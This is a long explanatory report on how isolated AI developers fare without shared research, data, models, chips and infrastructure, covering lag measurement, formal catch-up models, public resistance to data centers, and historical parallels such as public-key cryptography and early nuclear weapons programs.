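# Building frontier AI in isolation, and public resistance to its adoption

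## What a frontier developer needs, and what stands between a model and its use

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its makers don't write its rules by hand but adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the program predicts well what comes next in an enormous body of writing. Chatbots, coding assistants and agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks of many steps) all start with this procedure. Almost a billion people now use such systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts. The frontier is the highest capability that any of these systems has reached at a given date, as far as outsiders can measure it. Few companies build systems at the frontier. A researcher from CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, named systems from Google,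 OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta in testimony to Congress.

Frontier developers rely on other people's papers, data, models, chips and data centers, and it is unclear how far one would get alone. Once a capable model exists, its spread still depends on people allowing the data centers it runs in, paying for it and tolerating it at work.

### How a model is made

Pre-training comes first and takes most of the compute, meaning the arithmetic that the chips carry out. Developers cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words), show the program a stretch of them, let it guess the next one and shift the weights slightly toward the right answer. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is an unusually full record of the work. The largest of the team's six models has about 379 billion parameters,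 of which some 23.6 billion are active on any one token, and it went through 15.1 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb counts six operations per active parameter per token, which gives

6 × (23.6 × 10⁹) × (15.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations.

A few thousand specialized chips can be enough for a run of this size. Pre-training a general-purpose model generally takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips running for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

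Post-training turns the raw text predictor into something a customer would want. Developers train it further on worked demonstrations. They also use reinforcement learning, in which a person or an automatic checker scores the model's attempts and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For the K2 flagship this took 13.3 days. Post-training needs less compute than pre-training but a great deal of human labor, some of which machine-written training examples have begun to replace.

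In deployment, the developer builds the model into a product with a chat window, safety filters and web search, and runs it on servers for whoever may use it. Every answer requires further compute. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, use much more.

The cost of all this depends on what one counts. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments, lists about $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developers used 2,048 chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Lu and colleagues warn that published costs often cover only the final training run, which explains part of the gap.

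Money does not buy everything a training run needs, either. During pre-training of the K2 flagship, the loss, a measure of prediction error, jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run repeatedly restarted from a recent saved copy and hit the same problem at nearly the same place. A little further on, it restarted from a single copy more than forty times. Training got past each stretch only after a rollback to an older copy, and the K2 Team deliberately leaves it to an engineer to decide how far back to go. Such judgment is tacit knowledge, skill that people pass on through practice and contact and mostly do not write down. A project can lose it when people leave, and Lu and colleagues estimate that the departure of one lead architect can delay a frontier project for months or even years.

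A frontier developer also needs physical infrastructure. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a House of Representatives committee, cites an International Energy Agency forecast that the electricity demand of American data centers will more than double between 2024 and 2030, to roughly 9 percent of the national total. Developers wait for permits, grid connections, and transformers.

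### Isolation comes in degrees

An isolated developer is a company or state that builds AI without one or more of the inputs that others share. It is hard to name one that lacks them all. Even the K2 Team, which released its data, code and training logs for anyone to reuse, relied on others. It took the dimensions of three of its models from Qwen3, a model family by the Chinese company Alibaba, and the layout of its two largest from DeepSeek. Much of its text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and its chips came from Nvidia. Two other developers' models generated some 1.2 trillion tokens of its mathematical training text.

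| Shared input | What a developer loses without it |
|---|---|
| Published research | Designs and settings that others have already tested; it must repeat the experiments, dead ends included |
| Data | Text and problem sets that others gathered and cleaned; it must collect, license or generate its own |
| Other developers' models | Strong models whose outputs it can train on, and finished weights to start from |
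| Chips | Speed; the same run takes longer or has to shrink |
| Infrastructure | Rented data centers with power already connected; it must build, and wait |

The third row covers distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation is cheap, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system. But the method needs a stronger model to exist already, so it cannot advance the frontier by itself. A developer that relies on distillation can stay close to the frontier without having shown that it can advance it.

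These losses arrive at different speeds. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Chan expects measures against distillation to take effect sooner, because they affect the post-training of releases between flagships. He expects limits on rented computing power to disrupt the long pre-training runs behind the flagships. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports a similar forecast within Moonshot, a Beijing developer that prefers to rent its computing power abroad. If Moonshot lost that access entirely, the six months between its major releases could become twelve or more. This forecast comes from one anonymous person, and no one has yet observed the delay.

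The inputs can also partly substitute for one another. Chan observes that Chinese developers short of chips have put more effort into efficient designs and distillation. How much a cutoff hurts a developer therefore depends on which other inputs it can still get, and the developers grouped together as "isolated" differ considerably in what they can get.

A secret state project, such as a military laboratory, can read every published paper and download every free model while giving nothing back, but it forgoes outside criticism, paying customers and easy movement of staff. A firm that chooses secrecy is barely isolated, because it buys the same chips as everyone else and hires from its rivals. Its secrecy mainly disadvantages others. Chan reports that American companies have shared less of their most advanced findings as the scale and cost of compute grew, and CSET's witness argued that the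 US government has a national security interest in protecting those companies' trade secrets.

Laboratories in a sanctioned country are in nearly the reverse position. Foreign governments withhold chips and rented computing power from them, but researchers there and abroad still read each other's papers, and many Chinese laboratories publish their models with detailed technical reports.

A government that wants a national model can usually choose its inputs freely but has a limited budget. It can pay for access to someone else's model, license one and run it at home, adapt a free one, or build one from scratch. These options differ greatly in cost. In the figures that Lu and colleagues collected, Switzerland's Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model built from scratch, took about 6 million chip-hours. Llama-SEA-LION, a Singapore-backed model of the same size, took about 76,000 because its developers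 started from Meta's Llama. Meta had spent about 6.4 million chip-hours on Llama 3 70B. Owning a model doesn't mean it was built independently. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes a Korean model that its developers pre-trained on a cluster they set up with Microsoft's cloud software.

### Measuring the frontier and the lag

Outsiders judge models by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Since no single benchmark covers much, analysts also combine many into an index that places all models on one scale. The best-known index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI.

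Lag is the time between the leader reaching a capability and a follower reaching it. On an index, it is the time since the leader first had the follower's current score. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that the best Chinese models now score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier.

Others report the gap as a share of the score rather than a length of time. Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese shortfall at 6 percent in June 2026, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state-run China Daily, put it at around 3 percent. Both figures are consistent with a lag of half a year. If the leader scores 95 on a test and the follower scores 92, the gap is about 3 percent whether the leader passed 92 last week or six months ago. Scores also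 converge as they near a test's maximum, so a shrinking percentage is poor evidence of a shrinking lag.

Measuring the American lead in months is also imperfect because Epoch dates models by public release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that American companies often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, and it adds two months to the American lead to account for this. Some upward correction seems right, but the two-month figure is the author's personal estimate.

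Lag also differs from catch-up time, which *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) defines as the number of months the leader could stop and still be ahead. Lag looks backward at the leader's pace, and catch-up time looks forward at the follower's:

catch-up time = lag × (leader's past pace ÷ follower's pace once the leader has stopped).

If the leader halted, a follower seven months behind and moving steadily at half the leader's former speed would need fourteen months to catch up. If much of the follower's speed came from copying the leader, the halt would slow it down too, and the commonly quoted lag would understate the lead.

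All of this assumes that equal scores mean equal ability, which is doubtful. Test questions leak into training data. Many benchmarks are old or cover a narrow set of tasks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems do better on tests than in real work. Developers also choose where to improve. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) found that each ten points by which a developer trailed the best rival in a category of test went with, on average, 4.8 more points of improvement there in its next release (a coefficient of 0.48). The coefficient can't show how much of that came from honest work on weak spots, from training aimed at the test, or from noise, since an unluckily low score tends to rise next time.

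A model can also match a rival on one test and be clearly behind on others. The K2 flagship beats one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models on a benchmark of tool use, but its developers name expert-level science as its main gap. Better evidence of parity would be similar scores on new problems that neither developer could have trained on, or customers who get the same paid work done with either model. A developer's resources are even weaker evidence than test scores. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, complains that people in Washington keep mistaking resources for capabilities and ambitions for achievements.

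### From a capable model to a used one

Writers on AI use "diffusion" to mean two things. One is knowledge diffusion, the spread of methods and results from the leading developers to others, which is how *Agreements Have a Clock* uses the word. The other is adoption, the use of the technology by people, firms and governments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses this second sense when it describes systems that "diffuse" unevenly across countries. The two don't always go together. Chinese models trail American ones in capability, yet developers download them more often from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, as Chan told Congress. (Downloads are free and may not lead to use. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours.) Similarly, a government can pay for a good national model while its citizens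 keep using ChatGPT, a risk that Lu and colleagues want officials to weigh before they build anything.

The public can hinder the use of a capable model at several points. Residents and local officials can refuse permission for a data center or its power line. Customers, including public agencies, can decline to buy. Employees can resist or quietly avoid a tool that management has already paid for, so sales can exceed use. Legislatures and courts can restrict what developers may build and what anyone may do with it.

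These refusals affect different parts of the process. A boycott leaves the existing model unchanged and affects the next one only by reducing the developer's revenue. A law can affect any stage, but only within its jurisdiction. Blocking a data center reduces the compute available for both training models and serving them to users.

Isolation and public consent therefore both affect where a developer can get data center capacity. A developer that cannot rent abroad must build at home, where local residents have a say. If residents refuse a data center, the developer has to rent capacity elsewhere. Whether a refusal reduces total capacity or only moves it depends on how many other places will accept data centers. The Business Times reports that Moonshot has stepped up its efforts to rent in Europe now that an American rule restricts its access to advanced US chips in overseas data centers.

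Open-weight models also matter to both developers and users. Anyone can download the trained parameters of such a model, usually without the training data or the full training code. A developer that is behind can use them to build on years of other people's work. Users can fall back on them when a company or a government cuts off a closed service, and no one can recall them after release. Running them still requires hardware. The K2 flagship's weights fill 758 gigabytes and need a server with several data-center chips, while the smallest model in the family takes 2.2 gigabytes and suits a phone. Opposition to data centers could therefore limit the use of large models like the flagship, but would hardly affect models that run on a phone.

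Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Formal models show what follows from assumptions about compute and the leakage of ideas, but not whether those assumptions hold. Historical cases show that something has happened at least once, under conditions that may not recur. Natural experiments, in which an outside event cuts off one group of researchers and spares another, come closest to establishing cause and effect, but they often come from fields other than AI. Training records show how much compute and which methods went into a model, but only for developers that disclose them. Case reports and policy episodes concern AI itself, but several things usually change at once, so it is hard to tell which mattered. Surveys record what people say they would accept, while canceled projects, strikes and abandoned tools show what people did, though newspapers are more likely to report a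 protest than a data center that opens on schedule.

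## Formal models of how a follower catches up

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how much a follower that had been copying the leader would slow down if the leader halted. The calculation is in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a paper on what would make two rival countries keep an agreement to pause AI development. The main equation, which also applies to two companies, sets the follower's monthly progress equal to what its own research yields plus a fixed share of its gap to the leader.

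### The follower equation

In symbols,

dB/dt = a₀ · e^(γt) · φ(B)/φ(0) + δ · (F − B).

B is the follower's capability and F is the leader's. Both are measured on an index that equals 0 when AI systems can automate machine learning engineering and 1 when they surpass human scientists in every field. Time t is measured in months, so dB/dt is the follower's progress per month.

The term before the plus sign is the follower's own research, which starts at speed a₀ when the follower's capability is 0. The factor e^(γt) represents research capacity growing at a monthly rate γ as the follower installs more chips. φ(B) is the productivity of research assisted by models of capability B, and dividing by φ(0) expresses it relative to productivity at the zero point of the index. The term after the plus sign is knowledge diffusion. Each month the follower closes a share δ of the gap F − B by using methods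 that come from the leader. This term is zero once the follower catches up, because it then has nobody left to copy.

The equation is easier to follow with constant speeds. Let the leader advance by v each month and the follower's own research by a, and write G for the gap F − B. Then

dG/dt = v − a − δG.

The leader adds v to the gap every month, while the follower removes a through research and δG through diffusion. A wide gap shrinks, because there is a lot to copy, and a very narrow one grows. The gap settles where additions and removals balance, which means setting dG/dt to zero and solving for G:

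G* = (v − a)/δ.

With δ = 0 there is no such resting point, and the gap grows by v − a every month for as long as the leader researches faster. With any diffusion (δ > 0), a slower follower can stay a fixed distance behind indefinitely, though that distance is very large if δ is tiny.

Diffusion can't put the follower in front, since it fades to nothing as the gap closes. Only a leader that moves more slowly than the follower's own research, v < a, ever loses its place. If the leader halts altogether, v is zero, and the gap closes after

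T = (1/δ) · ln(1 + δG₀/a)

months, where G₀ is the gap at the moment of the halt.

### Twelve months with diffusion, twenty without

Gan applies the full equation to a scenario in which the follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. For both figures to hold, the follower has to close 10.6 percent of the gap each month, and diffusion has to supply 81 percent of its initial progress. At equal capability, the follower's own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's full speed. It could reach that speed with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute, under the model's assumption that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research.

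Suppose this follower loses all diffusion on the day the leader halts. For a follower that lives on its own research, the paper supplies the formula

T = (1/γ) · ln[1 + (1 − e^(−γL))/κ],

where L is the lag in months and κ the follower's research speed relative to the leader's. Putting in L = 6, κ = 0.131 and γ = 0.0578 (research capacity that doubles every year) makes the bracket 3.24 and T about 20.3 months. Gan doesn't report this figure; it is arithmetic from his formula. The constant-speed version, fitted to the same two targets, gives 29.5 months, because there the follower's research never speeds up.

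So a follower that loses four-fifths of its speed needs 20 months instead of 12. The delay is not longer because diffusion from a halted leader would have dwindled anyway, and the follower's own research capacity more than triples in the meantime. Partial measures cause shorter delays. In Gan's simulations, halving δ increases the time from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter increases it to 13.5.

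However, a halted leader is the most favorable case for an isolated developer. If the leader continues at constant speed and diffusion stops, the six-month lag passes 15 months within a year (again by arithmetic, from the constant-speed figures). To stay six months behind without diffusion, the follower would need half the leader's compute, roughly thirty times what its research now amounts to. Compute in the scenario doubles every six months, so a follower with half the leader's compute has what the leader had six months ago. It can retrace the leader's path, provided it makes the same discoveries with the same compute. Such a follower would catch a halted leader in six months, because the halt would not slow it down.

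None of these numbers describes a real country. Gan credits the six-month and 12-month targets to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation. AI Futures Project offers its numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about how fast AI would advance in the period concerned. But it does rely on the mechanism itself. It expects a slowdown of American companies to slow Chinese ones too, because there would be less to distill and steal.

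### Cheaper training helps the leader too

In Gan's equation methods take time to spread. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, begin by assuming that every improvement reaches everyone at once, so that developers differ only in what they spend. They write

p = f(i),

where p is a model's performance, i is the money a developer invests in training compute, and f combines how much computation a dollar buys with how well current methods use it. As f improves, any given performance gets cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Any given budget also buys a better model than before, and this performance effect applies to the leader's budget as much as anyone's. They adapted the pair from *Social and Governance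 Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which describes the same two effects for training data.

In one illustration, the largest spender reaches a new capability first, a mid-sized company reaches it later, and eventually an individual can afford it. By then the largest spender has moved further ahead, so followers reach each level of capability the leader once held but never catch up.

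Tasks with a maximum score are an exception. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and since then spending more could improve them only slightly.

Pilz and colleagues then relax the assumption of equal access. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. When leaders keep their methods private, the methods spread through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who change jobs. The two components of f then have different effects. Better chips still help anyone who is allowed to buy them, but better methods mainly help whoever found them, so the access effect slows down for everybody else.

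Whether the follower ever closes the gap also depends on the yardstick. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare two developers by effective compute, which is raw compute multiplied by gains in efficiency. The leader's grows b-fold every year and the follower's c-fold, with b > c > 1. They call a measure of performance P "meek" if the difference

P(bᵗC₀) − P(cᵗC₀)

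shrinks to zero as the years t pass, where C₀ is the compute both start with, and "mighty" if it doesn't. They prove that every measure with a maximum is meek. A measure without a maximum is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, which is extremely slow growth.

Whether a follower is catching up can depend on how the gap is measured. In an invented example, both developers start with a 50 percent error rate, and errors fall in proportion to C^(−0.15), where C is effective compute, which grows tenfold a year for the leader and threefold for the follower. Their scores are 7 percentage points apart after one year, 13 after five and less than 2 after twenty. Over the same period, the follower goes from making 1.2 times as many errors as the leader to making 37 times as many. A customer who wants a task done reasonably well would consider the follower caught up, but one who loses a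 lot from each failure would not.

This argument depends heavily on shared progress in methods, which Fogelson and colleagues admit is a simplification. They write that the follower could slow substantially if leaders keep their advances to themselves. The result still holds in the long run as long as shared progress doesn't fall to zero. By their definition c only has to exceed 1, so cheaper chips or the follower's own discoveries would also be enough. But the theorem doesn't establish how long this takes. In the example above, the gap in scores widens for about four years before it starts to narrow, and those years may be the ones that matter for a developer cut off today.

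### Borrowing takes research of one's own

The idea that a follower gains more when it is further behind comes from economic history. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, Gerschenkron (1962) argued that latecomers could borrow technology that the pioneer had been forced to invent, and that a country further behind had more to borrow. He was qualifying Marx's claim that industrial countries show the others a picture of their own future, which he thought partly true because nineteenth-century Germany had followed England's earlier path. In the term δ(F − B), the follower's gain likewise grows with the gap between F and B.

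Latecomers also differed from the pioneer in relying on banks and the state to gather and direct capital, and those further behind relied on them more. A government that pays for a national computing cluster because its private investors can't is doing something similar. This money can raise a, the follower's own research, but it can't replace borrowing from the pioneer. A country without access to the pioneer's machines or engineers has the disadvantage of being late without the benefit of borrowing.

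Even with access to outside knowledge, a follower must put effort into becoming able to use it. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) use the title phrase for a firm's ability to recognize the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows, so a firm builds it partly by doing its own research. They cite earlier studies in which firms with their own R&D made better use of outside information. They also draw on the psychology of learning, including an experiment in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP.

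They draw two warnings from this that bear on isolated developers. A firm that neglects a field early on may be unable to build up the skill later, because it can no longer understand what others are doing. And a group whose members all share one specialized language may communicate efficiently but lose the ability to use outside ideas. A laboratory that has worked alone for years could therefore regain access to everyone's papers and still be slow to benefit from them.

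Gan's equation leaves this out. It adds the follower's own research to diffusion, so a follower that did no research would still close the same share of the gap every month. In the constant-speed version, it would trail by 1/δ months, or about 7.5, while a follower whose research runs at a fifth of the leader's speed would trail by six. It is hard to believe that a developer would fall only six weeks further behind if it gave up all research.

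If Cohen and Levinthal are right, δ rises and falls with a, so anything that hampers the follower's research also hampers its learning. With constant speeds, cutting the follower's own research by 10 percent lengthens the 12-month catch-up to about 12.6 months if δ stays the same, and to 13.3 months if δ also falls by 10 percent. How far this applies to AI is uncertain, since Cohen and Levinthal studied firms in other industries. A company can also run a downloaded model without understanding how its makers trained it, but absorptive capacity should matter most when the company tries to improve on that model.

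### The size of δ

How much isolation slows a follower depends heavily on δ, which none of these models can determine. Gan infers it from two targets, the follower's current lag and the time it would need to catch a halted leader. If the two are equal, the follower's progress can't have come from diffusion, and δ is zero. The longer the catch-up time relative to the lag, the larger δ has to be. The 81 percent therefore follows from somebody's judgment that catching up would take a year.

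This consequence is also sensitive to the lag. Gan takes the lag from AI Futures Project, where it is a range of four to eight months. The table varies only the lag, keeping the 12-month catch-up time and assuming constant speeds. The diffusion shares are Gan's, and the columns for δ and for catching up without diffusion are calculated from his formulas.

| Lag | δ, share of the gap closed per month | Diffusion's share of progress | Catch-up time without diffusion |
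|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 24% | 94% | 67 months |
| 6 months | 13% | 80% | 30 months |
| 8 months | 7% | 58% | 19 months |

Varying the lag by two months in either direction, which is well within the uncertainty of the published estimates, gives a delay from isolation of anywhere between seven months and more than four years.

A single δ also combines channels that open and close separately, including published papers, downloadable models, distillation, job changes and theft. A developer might lose one channel and keep the rest, and the equation can't show which loss would matter most.

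Measuring the lag more precisely wouldn't settle the matter either. A developer that borrows four-fifths of its progress and one that borrows nothing but has half the leader's compute can both trail by six months for as long as the leader keeps advancing. An outside observer can tell them apart only when the leader stops or the follower loses access to the leader's work.

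## Historical cases of invention in isolation

Some governments and laboratories have lost access to the work of a leader in their field, and some inventors never had it. There are often records of how long they took without it, but these are hard to interpret because almost every isolated inventor was also short of something else, usually money, materials or trained staff.

### Inventions made more than once

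*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions that several people made independently at roughly the same time. The cases date from 1420 to 1901, according to the technology writer Kelly (2010). Five men claimed to have invented the steamboat, and at least six claimed to be the first to apply electricity to the railroad. Ogburn and Thomas suggested that the electric railroad was inevitable once railroads and electric motors existed.

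The sociologist Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961). He proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiples, so the ones made only once need explaining. One of his examples, retold in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, is Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century scientist who left many of his findings unpublished. Other people later made the same discoveries independently.

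The trouble with a list of multiples is that it leaves out everything that only one person invented, so it can't show how common multiples are. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each discovery within reach attracts independent successes at random, and write μ for the average number. The chance that exactly k people make it is then

P(k) = e^(−μ) · μ^k / k!

If μ is 1, nobody makes 37 percent of these discoveries, one person makes another 37 percent, and two or more people make the remaining 26 percent. Multiples are then 42 percent of the discoveries that anyone makes. If μ is 0.2, they are only about 10 percent. Someone who searched long enough could find 148 multiples in either case. Some singletons may also have been on their way to becoming multiples, since researchers usually stop when they read that someone else has finished, but nobody can count those. Kelly concedes in *Progression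 of the Inevitable* that a convincing proof of inevitability would require running history again.

Alexander Graham Bell beat Elisha Gray to the patent office by a few hours in 1876, and Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented integrated circuits in 1959, as Brian Potter recounts in an essay excerpted by (Roughly) Daily. Neither inventor in each pair needed the other's result, but they weren't very isolated, because both could draw on the same earlier science and parts. Such cases suggest that the last step of an invention often doesn't depend on any one person, but they are poor evidence about a developer that also lacks the earlier steps.

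### Public-key cryptography, in secret and in the open

In the 1970s a secret agency and researchers working in the open independently found a way for two people to exchange coded messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Their solution was public-key cryptography, in which the recipient publishes one key that anyone can use to lock a message and privately keeps a different key that unlocks it.

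James Ellis, who worked at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that public-key encryption was possible in principle. A wartime report from Bell Telephone Laboratories had given him the idea. His argument relied on tables far too large to use, and he couldn't find a practical version. Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined the agency, found one in 1973 using large prime numbers. In 1974 his colleague Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line.

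Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published the general idea in 1976 along with a method like Williamson's. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, arrived at essentially the method Cocks had found. GCHQ disclosed its work only in 1997.

The outside researchers knew nothing of GCHQ's work and found a practical method about four years after Cocks. They needed only published mathematics, not rare materials. GCHQ had access to the same mathematics but couldn't show Ellis's problem to anyone outside. GCHQ took nearly four years to get from Ellis's argument to a practical method, while the open researchers took about one year after Diffie and Hellman's paper. With only one case on each side, this difference could be luck. But Cocks reportedly solved the problem within an evening of hearing about it, so most of GCHQ's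 delay may have been the time the problem took to reach someone with the right training. Publication shortens that wait by showing the problem to more people.

### Nuclear weapons after 1945

Physical inventions take longer to repeat. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie (1996) compiled the approximate dates below for a chapter he wrote with fellow sociologist Graham Spinardi. The intervals are the differences between those dates.

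| Program | Start | First atomic test | Years taken | Further years to a hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 8 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | 3 |

The Soviet Union had the most detailed documents. Its physicists first inferred that the American project existed when one of them noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program, according to a review of the historian David Holloway's work in The New York Review of Books. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, gave a Soviet courier a description and diagram of the bomb the Americans were about to test. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, already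 had a team working on its own design, but they decided that copying the American one would be safer.

The copy took four years, even with Stalin's full backing. Most of that time probably went into building an industry. *Soviet atomic bomb project*, an encyclopedia article, dates the first Soviet reactor to late 1946, the first reactor for producing plutonium to mid-1948, and the first plutonium metal to mid-1949. The test followed on August 29, 1949, so soon after the first metal that the design can hardly have delayed the project.

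Accounts differ on how much espionage helped the Soviet program. Holloway believes that stolen secrets shortened it by months or even years, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). The same source quotes Igor Kurchatov, the program's scientific head, telling a party official that espionage had let his team bypass many laborious stages. In *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov reject the claim that intelligence officers deserve the credit instead of physicists. Khariton maintained that his team had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments anyway. He had his colleagues' reputation to defend, but the two accounts are compatible. A team can learn from a stolen description which of several approaches works and still have to check every number, particularly if it suspects that the description might be false.

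In September 1951 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own design, lighter and more powerful than the copy. This bomb is weak evidence about how long the physicists would have needed to build one from nothing without Fuchs, because by then they already had working reactors, trained staff and a successful test.

Britain's bomb project drew on people who had worked on the American one, rather than on documents as the Soviet project had. More than twenty members of a British mission had worked at Los Alamos, some in central roles, before the American McMahon Act of 1946 ended the collaboration. The scientists had left their written records behind, so they wrote a working manual from memory when they returned. They knew the bomb's components and principle well, but they often didn't know how to make the parts, because nobody in the mission had seen all of the laboratory's work. In 1944 planners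 had expected a postwar research establishment of fewer than 400 people for reactors and weapons together. By the start of 1952 it employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers. MacKenzie attributes the five years the British bomb took partly to a shortage of money for producing nuclear material and to other government bodies that wouldn't release skilled staff.

China lost Soviet help partway through its nuclear weapons program. The Soviet Union promised it a prototype bomb in 1957 but never delivered one. In 1960 it withdrew its experts, including weapons specialists whom the Chinese remembered as "mute monks who would read but not speak." By then Soviet advisers had supplied a reactor and plans for a uranium plant and had trained thousands of engineers. China tested a bomb in 1964. When the experts left, it mainly lacked the weapon design, and it already had much of the training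 and equipment that a design depends on.

Britain started with more inherited knowledge than the Soviet Union, including experienced people, but finished later because it committed fewer resources. These intervals are therefore a poor measure of how much isolation slows a program. They also cover only programs that succeeded. Iraq began in the mid-1970s, bought much of the equipment it needed from Western companies, and still had no bomb when war ended the program in 1991. An Israeli air raid on its reactor in 1981 explains some of the delay, and a lack of skilled staff explains more.

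### The Nth Country Experiment

Designing a nuclear weapon can be separated from the industry needed to build one, and Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, the second American weapons laboratory, deliberately separated them. In the spring of 1964, before China's first test, it asked two young physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon without using any secret information. The project took its name from "Nth country", a term of the time for whichever state might next acquire the bomb. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the project records that the US government has declassified.

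The physicists could use only open publications and unclassified technical help, including the laboratory's computers. The result had to be a credible weapon, powerful enough to matter militarily and give a small nation some influence in its foreign relations. The committee supervising them communicated with them only in writing, because a facial expression could have revealed that they were on the right track. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

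Livermore had expected the work to take a year. The final draft report was finished in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and the hypothetical test followed in April 1967. The laboratory concluded that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon. Dobson and Selden learned only after their last briefing there that their design would have worked, with a force comparable to the Hiroshima bomb. They considered their design credible without a test, but saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one.

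Three years is not a minimum, because the physicists chose the harder of the two known types of bomb and said they could have finished the other much sooner. They chose it partly because they found the problem more appealing, and two Livermore reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about quick results.

The project also did not cover a whole weapons program, since nobody built the device. According to its appendix, a typical plant for producing the nuclear material would cost $60 million, plus some $10 million a year to run with several hundred staff. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same, because these three had been strictly selected and ranked in the top quarter of American doctorates in physics. They were isolated from one body of secrets but otherwise had most of what a good American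 laboratory could offer.

### What documents leave out

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that a builder needs more than a design on paper. They distinguish tacit knowledge, or unwritten skill, from explicit knowledge, which they define as "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols" (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). Anyone can copy explicit knowledge, but a later builder who has only documents must recreate the tacit part, and there is no reason to expect this to be easier the second time. If a whole generation stopped designing nuclear weapons, the skill could die out with its holders, which would uninvent the weapons in an important though limited sense.

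They draw on three kinds of evidence, which MacKenzie sets out at length. One is the growth of Los Alamos. In 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that about six theorists could solve the theoretical problems, and the first plans were for 38 scientists and assistants, plus five secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000, many of them doing engineering work that the physicists had taken for granted.

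More evidence comes from interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that their best computer models were only approximations and that they relied on judgment formed through years of tests alongside experienced colleagues. MacKenzie concedes that some of them had a motive to say this, because it helped the case against a ban on nuclear testing. But he adds that neither the few who favored a ban nor the laboratories' computer specialists denied the role of judgment.

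The third is how the weapons spread. No later program took less time than the original. Livermore, founded in 1952, had access to Los Alamos's documents but few experienced weapons designers, and its first two tests failed. American officials have said that China gave Pakistan a tested design, which the Pakistanis still needed several years to master.

This last kind of evidence is weaker than it looks. Livermore's failures came partly from its choice to try something new instead of copying Los Alamos. The first foreign tests all seem to have succeeded, which MacKenzie admits counts against a strong version of the argument. Almost every country also had to make its own nuclear material, so no one can say how long the design alone would have taken. The Nth Country physicists produced a workable design without any contact with weapons designers, but they never had to manufacture it, and the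 Soviet and British teams had most of their trouble with manufacture.

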